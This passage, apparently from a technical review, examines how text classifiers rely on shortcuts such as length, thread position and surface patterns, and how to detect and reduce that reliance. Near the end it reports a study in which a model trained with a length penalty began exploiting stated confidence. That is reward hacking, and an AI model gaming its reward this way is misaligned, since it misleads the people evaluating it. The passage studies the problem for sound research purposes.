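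GPT-4o rewrote each pair to remove the pattern and keep the relation between the sentences. The code that detects the pattern then checked that it was gone. Qwen3-32B labelled the new pair without access to the intended label, and rewrites that failed went back to GPT-4o with feedback. In one example, the first sentence describes Nepalese temples built as pagodas, and the second says that no such temples exist because "no one" knows the style. The rewrite says that the style is unknown, which removes the telltale words but keeps the contradiction.

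For each accepted rewrite, the program calculated

Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited pair) − *p*(label | original pair)

where "label" is the one that the pattern predicts. The researchers counted a pattern as confirmed if the probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant at the 1% level. Over three training runs, they consistently confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten.

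| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average change (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| The second sentence has a negation | Contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradicts | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
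| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The pattern in the last row has the strongest association with a label, and Ravuru and Srivastava treat it as evidence that a strong association doesn't guarantee reliance. They are right in general, but this example doesn't establish it. The average fall was larger than for the pattern in the row above, and with only 27 pairs the test had roughly a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

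The evidence for the confirmed effects has weaknesses too. A person who checked 50 of the sentence-pair rewrites judged that five had drifted from the original label, usually towards "neutral". If a tenth of all the rewrites were no longer contradictions, and BERT correctly lowered its probability of contradiction by 0.8 for each, the average would fall by 8 percentage points even if BERT used no shortcut. However, Ravuru and Srivastava describe the five as borderline and say a more lenient count would accept all 50. RoBERTa also barely responded to some of the same rewrites, which is hard to explain if they had changed the label.

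Drift towards "neutral" can't explain the length result, because it would raise the probability of "neutral" instead of lowering it. But a second sentence is often neutral because it adds details that the first doesn't mention, and shortening it may remove some of them, which can weaken the evidence for the label even if the label remains correct. The edits also removed other patterns in the same pair, so 11.1 points is an upper estimate of the effect of length.

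UNMASK found no reliance on words such as "excellent" and "stupid" in two collections of film reviews. Five of these word patterns in one collection and eight in the other had enough examples to test, and removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. This is a useful control because it shows that the test doesn't confirm every pattern. BERT may still use "excellent", because the rewrites had to preserve the reviewer's opinion and other words could supply the same evidence.

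The method also can't show whether a pattern is a shortcut. In a collection of online comments, Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed all ten patterns for both models. The largest effect came from insults such as "idiot", which most moderators would accept as a reason to call a comment toxic. Another of the patterns was the mention of racial or religious groups, which most moderators would not accept as a reason.

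UNMASK is limited to patterns that a short piece of code can detect, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style. Thread position and message length are easy to detect with code, and position is also easy to edit. One run of the main experiment cost about $10 in language model fees. Developers can use the resulting rules to test and retrain a classifier.

### When a classifier fails on new data

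Testing on another forum shows whether a classifier still works where the old associations may not hold, but the test can't identify the cause of a failure because many things differ between forums. Developers can look for the cause by changing one property of the new data at a time to match the original forum. Suppose moderators on the new forum open every thread with a notice, so users' opening questions are at position 2 instead of position 1. If subtracting 1 from every position restores most of the lost accuracy, position was the main problem.

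A July 2026 study of fake news shows how easily researchers can settle on a cause without such a test. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa on Ax-to-Grind, a collection of 10,083 Urdu news articles in which fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. He then tested it on Notri-Fact, another Urdu collection, with 6,711 fake and 6,677 real articles. Both classes in Notri-Fact average roughly 160 to 170 words. The model classified 13,350 of the 13,388 articles as fake.

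Haroon concludes that the model had learned to treat long articles as fake. This is plausible because the articles in Notri-Fact are long compared with those in the training data. But one of the main figures he offers as evidence is wrong, and the other results fit the explanation less well than he suggests.

### A score that can't be right

Haroon reports a macro F1 of 0.005 on Notri-Fact. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and the F1 score for one class is

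F1 = 2 × correct predictions of the class / (predictions of the class + actual members of the class)

The model called 38 articles real. If *t* of those really were real, then

F1(real) = 2*t* / (38 + 6,677)

F1(fake) = 2 × (6,673 + *t*) / (13,350 + 6,711)

The paper doesn't give *t*, but it must be between 0 and 38.

| *t* | F1 (real) | F1 (fake) | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.665 | 0.333 | 0.498 |
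| 17 | 0.005 | 0.667 | 0.336 | 0.501 |
| 38 | 0.011 | 0.669 | 0.340 | 0.504 |

The macro F1 is therefore about 0.34, whatever *t* is. The reported 0.005 matches the F1 of the "real" class alone, and with *t* = 17 the accuracy also matches the reported 0.501. Haroon coded real articles as 1, and common scoring software reports the F1 of class 1 by default, which may explain the error. The reported macro precision of 0.250 doesn't fit either, because it would require all 38 "real" predictions to be wrong, which would make the accuracy 0.498 instead of 0.501.

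Accuracy provides a quick check for this kind of mistake. With two classes and an accuracy of *A*, macro F1 can't be lower than *A* / (1 + *A*), which is 0.333 when *A* is 0.5. The paper reports macro F1 scores of 0.006, 0.251 and 0.004 for three other tests with accuracies of about 0.50, so those scores can't be right either.

The correction matters because Haroon argues that a score as low as 0.005 is possible only if the model gives nearly every article the same label. On balanced data, that would produce a macro F1 of 0.333, while a score of 0.005 would mean that the model got almost every article wrong. The prediction counts still show that it labeled nearly every article fake, and its 50.1% accuracy is no better than guessing. It may have given fake articles higher scores than real ones, as DistilBERT did on new topics in the ISOT audit, but Haroon doesn't report AUC, which would test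 this.

### Whether length caused the failure

Haroon also tested the role of length by cutting every Ax-to-Grind article to at most 50 words, then training and testing a new model on the shortened collection. F1 fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, so a model can evidently do well on this collection using just the first 50 words of each article.

This test doesn't show whether the original model relied on length, because the capped articles were given to a newly trained model. Length also remained a clue after the cap. The cap mainly shortened fake articles, so an article with exactly 50 words was still more likely to be fake. A lower cap that nearly every article reached would have been a better test.

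The averages may also exaggerate the difference between the classes. Across Ax-to-Grind, articles have a mean length of 96 tokens but a median of 39, so a minority of very long articles raises the mean. The overlap between the two classes' lengths would be more informative, but Haroon doesn't report it.

The strongest reason for doubt is that when he repeated the test with two collections of English news and two of sarcastic or ironic posts, the failures didn't correspond to the differences in length.

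| Trained on | Average words in each class | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind | 117 fake, 35 real | Notri-Fact | 50.1% |
| Notri-Fact | About 170 fake, 160 real | Ax-to-Grind | 77.3% |
| WELFake | 893 fake, 679 real | ISOT | 50.0% |
| ISOT | 429 fake, 395 real | WELFake | 50.1% |
| Sarcasm Corpus V2 | 42 sarcastic, 56 not | TweetEval | 64.0% |
| TweetEval | 14 ironic, 14 not | Sarcasm Corpus V2 | 50.0% |

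The model trained on ISOT failed even though articles in the dataset's two classes had similar lengths, and Haroon attributes that failure mainly to the publishers' writing styles. He suggests that length contributed to the WELFake model's failure. But the software cut every article to 256 tokens, and the average WELFake article had 1,127, so little of the difference in length reached the model.

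In the last row, the clearest case, ironic and ordinary tweets had the same average length, so the training data offered little basis for using length to detect irony. Haroon nevertheless attributes the failure to length. It's unclear whether the test ran properly, because the paper says in one place that it failed the same way every time and in another that a technical error prevented its completion.

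The two Urdu collections also differ in subject. Common words in Ax-to-Grind include "Pakistan", "Trump" and "president", while those in Notri-Fact include "team", "runs" and "film". The fair accuracy in the other direction suggests that their definitions of "fake" aren't completely different, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from the effects of topic and style.

Two further tests could help show whether length explains why the model labeled nearly everything in Notri-Fact fake. Haroon could cut the Notri-Fact articles to about 35 words and run the original model on them. If it had learned that long articles are fake, it should label many more of the shortened articles real. He could also train a new model on fake and real Ax-to-Grind articles matched for length, then test it on Notri-Fact. If that model still labeled nearly everything fake, the difference in length between the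 classes couldn't be the main cause. He ran neither test, and he didn't test the model with the 50-word cap on Notri-Fact.

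## Reducing dependence on position and length

A developer who finds that a classifier relies on thread position or message length can drop the feature, keep it as is, or limit its influence. The criteria of acceptance and stability are enough to decide the easy cases. For example, a classifier that looks for opening questions should receive thread position, but an abuse classifier should not.

The reply classifier is a harder case because thread position stands in for reasons that the task accepts, but may not do so on another forum. The best option is usually to give the classifier the earlier messages instead of the position number. If that isn't practical, developers can keep the number and train the classifier in a way that forces it to learn from the words too.

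### Why dropping the word count leaves length in the text

Removing word count as an input feature does very little to reduce a classifier's dependence on length, because the classifier can still pick up length from the text. Baillargeon and Lamontagne's transformers learned to classify by length without receiving a word count.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) points to one way a classifier can detect a message's length. Many classifiers represent a text by the average of its tokens' vectors, which tends to be smaller for longer texts because differences between words cancel out. If those differences were independent, their average would be about 3.2 times smaller in a 100-word message than in a 10-word one (√10 ≈ 3.2). The size of the vector is then a clue to length, so developers who want to stop a model from using length have to change the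 training data or the training method.

### Balancing the classes by length

If long and short messages are equally likely to have each label, length can't predict the label. Developers can arrange this using only the lengths and labels of their training messages.

Baillargeon and Lamontagne took the Amazon and Yelp reviews that they had altered so that positive reviews were shorter, discarded every review whose length occurred in only one class, and trained RoBERTa on the rest. They also tried rewriting the reviews instead. They inserted mask tokens to lengthen the short class and replaced pairs of neighbouring words with single mask tokens to shorten the long class. In both cases, RoBERTa filled in the masks. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test sets.

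| Reviews and overlap in length | No remedy | Discarding | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 80% | 87.7% | 95.4% | 90.4% |
| Amazon, 50% | 70.3% | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Amazon, 25% | 60.0% | 94.7% | 69.2% |
| Amazon, none | 53.2% | Impossible | 62.8% |
| Yelp, 80% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 86.6% |
| Yelp, 50% | 74.6% | 97.8% | 73.9% |
| Yelp, 25% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 79.1% |
| Yelp, none | 56.0% | Impossible | 69.0% |

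Discarding training examples restored accuracy to the level of models trained on unaltered reviews, even when only a narrow range of lengths remained. Rewriting them helped less and sometimes did harm, but unlike discarding, it works when the classes don't overlap in length at all. Each result comes from one training run.

Discarding data was easier with these datasets than it usually is. The researchers had created the imbalance by removing one end of each class's length range, so the two classes still had similar lengths where their ranges overlapped. On a real forum, lengths may differ within the overlap too, and developers would then have to balance the classes within narrow length bands. Suppose a forum has 1,000 messages in each of three length bands, and 70% of the short messages, 40% of the medium and 15% of the long need a reply. Keeping equal numbers of both labels in each band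 leaves 600, 800 and 300 messages, so the developers lose 43% of their data.

Matching also raises the share of messages that need a reply from 42% to 50%, so the classifier's probabilities will be too high unless the developers adjust them. Weighting each message by P(*y*) / P(*y* | band) avoids both problems. The weight is 2.8 for a long message that needs a reply and 0.6 for a short one. However, a few heavily weighted messages, and any errors in their labels, can have a large influence on training.

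The same procedure works for thread position. Risch and Krestel did something similar when they compared comments only with others at the same position.

### Hiding the metadata at random

Developers who want to keep thread position can hide it from the classifier for a random half of the messages at each training step. They replace the number with a fixed value and add an input that indicates whether the position is hidden. They have to hide fields that carry the same information, such as position and a first-in-thread flag, in the same messages.

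Hiding position in some training examples counteracts gradient starvation, in which an easy feature slows the learning of the others. If the model classifies a message correctly from position alone with a margin of 3, hiding position half the time raises the message's average error signal from 0.047 to about 0.27, until the model has learned something from the words.

Training still rewards the classifier for using position when it is visible, so this method provides a fallback without removing the shortcut. It suits a forum where the position field is sometimes missing or where developers may want to switch the field off later. It does not address length that the model infers from the text.

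### Making the main model learn what the metadata misses

In a product of experts, developers first train a small model on the metadata only. They then freeze it and train the main model on the text, adding the two models' log-odds scores:

combined score = metadata model's score + text model's score

Adding the log-odds is equivalent to multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1, hence the name. Training adjusts the text model to make the combined score correct. Afterwards, the developers use only the text model.

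The text model learns little from messages that the metadata model already gets right. Where the metadata model is wrong, the text model has to use evidence in the words that outweighs the metadata. It also gains little from inferring length, because the metadata model already accounts for it. The method is therefore useful even when the developers never intended to supply a word count.

The drawback is that the metadata model also captures the effect of content that correlates with the metadata. If opening messages need replies because they contain questions, thread position will predict the label, and the text model will learn less about questions than it should.

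Ravuru and Srivastava tested this method on sentence pairs, using a small model that received only the surface patterns UNMASK had confirmed in them. They measured accuracy on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that assume two sentences agree because they share words. The best version, which also gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label, raised BERT's accuracy by 12.58 percentage points, from about 52.4% to 65.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs fell by at most 1.2 points.

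BERT's gain varied a lot across the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points in the final accuracy. RoBERTa gained only 4.1 points, but it had started at 74.5%. Developers need to know which features to give the small model, which is easy for position and length but much harder for patterns nobody has noticed.

### Retraining only the last layer

Developers can use less compute by training the classifier normally, freezing everything except its last layer, and retraining that layer on balanced data. To balance for length, they would group messages by length band and label, and keep the same number from each group. The last layer can then rely less on length and more on whatever the frozen layers have extracted from the content.

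Ravuru and Srivastava used this method on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not. They made the groups with UNMASK's patterns, six of which contain words for identities such as religions or races. To measure worst-group accuracy, they divided the test comments into 16 groups by toxicity and by which of eight identities a comment mentions, and took the lowest accuracy of any group.

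| Training method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Last layer retrained | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% |

Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier reached 70.1% by retraining the last layer on hand-labelled groups, so the automatic patterns worked about as well. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

The ranking reverses on sentence pairs, where retraining the last layer did no better than ordinary training on HANS and lowered BERT's score by 3.4 points on ordinary pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer can't correct for patterns that are spread across three labels. It can also only use the features that the frozen layers already provide, so if a model learned little besides length, there may be no better features to use. Switching off the attention heads that carry a shortcut, as Eshuijs and colleagues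 did, also leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

Suppressing a shortcut can also shift errors from one class to the other. With the product of experts, UNMASK's patterns produced fewer false alarms than a simple list of telltale words on harmless comments about all eight identities, but the classifier missed more toxic comments aimed at them.

### Penalising rules that differ between forums

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) doesn't require developers to name the shortcut. It needs training data from at least two environments, such as two forums, between which the shortcut's link with the label varies. The usual version minimises

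Σₑ [ *R*ₑ + λ × (∂*R*ₑ/∂*w*)² ]

The sum runs over the environments, and *R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e*. The number *w* multiplies all of the model's scores and is always 1. The derivative shows whether slightly larger or smaller scores would reduce the loss in that environment. If they would, the model isn't optimal there, and the objective adds a penalty weighted by λ.

Suppose a rule based on thread position is right 90% of the time on one forum and 70% on another. A model trained on both would treat the rule as 80% reliable, which is too low for the first forum and too high for the second. Under invariant risk minimization (IRM) with a penalty weight of λ = 100, this model has a total loss of 1.00 and a total penalty of 3.84, or 4.84 combined. A model that ignores position has a loss of 1.39 and no penalty, so it scores better. If the rule were right 80% of the time on both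 forums, the model that uses it would also have no penalty, and IRM would favor the shortcut because of its lower loss.

Grunenwald and colleagues compared IRM with ordinary training on three tasks: judging whether book reviews are helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. They froze all of DistilBERT's layers and trained only a final linear layer, so both methods adjusted the same weights.

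In the film task, the shortcut was the length of the description, and the researchers kept only the shortest and longest quarters. Long romances and short thrillers made up 70% of one environment and 90% of the other, and the reversed test set contained only short romances and long thrillers. The news task also used length, with a typical length band for each topic. In the book task, helpful reviews tended to have high star ratings.

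They also planted words in the texts. In some experiments the word depended on the label, and in others it depended on a hidden cause that also influenced the label.

| Task | Shortcut | Usual pattern: ordinary | Usual pattern: IRM | Reversed: ordinary | Reversed: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Length | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |
| Films | Word from label | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
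| Films | Word from hidden cause | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| News | Length | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| News | Word from label | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| News | Word from hidden cause | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Books | Star rating | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| Books | Word from label | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Books | Word from hidden cause | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |

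IRM was better on all nine reversed tests, by 7 to 58 points, and worse on all nine tests with the usual pattern, by 2 to 12 points. It worked even when the two environments differed only a little, though it generally did better when they differed more.

The gain of 49 points in the film task probably depends on noisy labels. In a separate search for a good value of λ, the researchers flipped a fifth of the training labels, and ordinary training scored 20.0% on the reversed lengths, close to the 20.9% in the table. With correct labels, it scored 54.2% and IRM scored 70.7%, so IRM's advantage may be nearer 17 points when the labels are correct. Flipped labels make the content a less reliable predictor, which gives a classifier more reason to use length.

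The same search casts doubt on the results for hidden causes. Ordinary training beat IRM in all 12 of those conditions, although the paper describes IRM as consistently better. The researchers also chose λ by comparing accuracy on reversed data, which developers wouldn't normally have.

Two further experiments used less artificial shortcuts. One used short biographies, where the shortcut was the link between gender and profession. The researchers strengthened this link in the training data and reversed it in the test data. IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43% to 79%. The gain was larger for similar professions, whose biographies contain less information that distinguishes them. But for attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy only from 8% to 47%, still slightly worse than guessing.

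The other experiment used film reviews and the planted actors' names from Eshuijs and colleagues. The second column shows accuracy on a mixture of unaltered reviews, reviews with a helpful name and reviews with a misleading one. The last two columns show how many points accuracy fell when the name was misleading.

| Training | Accuracy | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
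| Ordinary | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

With the largest penalty, the name still misled the model on negative reviews, and its effect on positive reviews had reversed, so the average loss of only 4.9 points makes the model look more robust than it was. A small penalty did not reduce accuracy but left most of the shortcut in place.

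IRM can also fail when the share of each label differs between environments. Suppose certain words are four times as common in messages that need a reply as in those that don't. A message with those words has a 73% chance of needing a reply on a forum where 40% of messages need one, but a 31% chance on a forum where 10% do. No single rule is optimal on both forums, so IRM may penalise a good feature. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this by keeping the shares equal. They also explain that IRM fails if a hidden cause affects the label more strongly in one environment than in another, as it might if one forum's moderators gave priority to new members.

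Earlier studies found that invariant risk minimization (IRM) helped little when the environments were ordinary domains or genres, and more when researchers built the environments to differ in a known shortcut. A forum developer may therefore find it useful to treat two forums with different posting habits as environments, but splitting one forum at random does not help. It is also unclear how well the results carry over to models with all their layers trained.

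### Scoring answers as if they had equal length

When a language model judges other models' answers, developers often can't retrain the judge. They can correct its scores instead. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

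log-odds of winning = quality + *b* × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + difficulty

Quality is a constant for each model, and difficulty depends on the instruction. The tanh function levels off, so very large differences in length don't count for much more than moderate ones. Setting the length term to zero and recalculating the probabilities gives the length-controlled win rate. For example, if quality is −0.4, *b* is 0.8, difficulty is zero and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the judge prefers the model's answer 55% of the time. At equal length, it would win 40% of the time.

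GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was asked to be concise or detailed, while its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

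The correction let developers inflate their model's score by cutting its bad answers to a few characters. The regression then attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. This raised one GPT-4 model's score from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on the length coefficient reduced the inflated score to 12.2%.

Researchers still use the method. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports win rates on this benchmark with and without length control. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses a similar correction built into a newer benchmark, Arena-Hard-v2. On hard prompts, the correction lowered the score of the paper's own method from 20.4 to 17.3, leaving it only 0.4 points above the nearest competing method.

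Length control changes only the score, whereas penalising length during training changes the model and can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell as answers got longer. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84.

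Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training had shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence, since leaving out doubts is an easy way to shorten an answer. Shorter answers may also have left less room to work out the facts, which would lower accuracy without any such shift. Either way, the penalty would have looked successful if only length had been tested. Lamparth and colleagues point out that length-controlled win rates don't reveal changes in other features such as confidence. Developers who remove thread position from a classifier should likewise repeat their tests on the remaining metadata, because the model may now rely more on the author's role or the time of day.

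### When the feature is partly legitimate

The main objection to all these methods is that they can remove useful information. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) notes that more informative answers are usually longer, so a judge that ignores length entirely loses a clue to quality.

Wang and Culotta measured this trade-off by removing words such as "Spielberg" from classifiers of short texts. AUC fell by about 20% on film and book reviews where those words pointed to the correct label, but rose by up to 20% for films and 30% for books where they pointed to the wrong one. The combined score fell only because the test data contained more texts where the words pointed to the correct label.

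The size of the loss therefore depends on the mixture of messages, and developers should measure it on data from the place where they will use the classifier. In the film task, IRM lowers accuracy by 7.8 points on descriptions with the usual length pattern and raises it by 49.2 points on reversed ones. If a share *q* of new descriptions resemble the reversed test set and the rest follow the usual pattern, IRM is more accurate when 49.2*q* > 7.8(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above about 14%. A developer who tested only on held-out training data would miss the gain on reversed descriptions.

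A random sample of 400 newly labelled messages is enough to estimate accuracy to within about 4 or 5 percentage points. If developers can't get such a sample, they can report accuracy separately for messages that fit the old pattern and messages that go against it, and estimate how common each kind will be. This reply applies only to features that fail on stability. Developers should still drop a feature that fails on acceptance, even if it improves accuracy on every forum.
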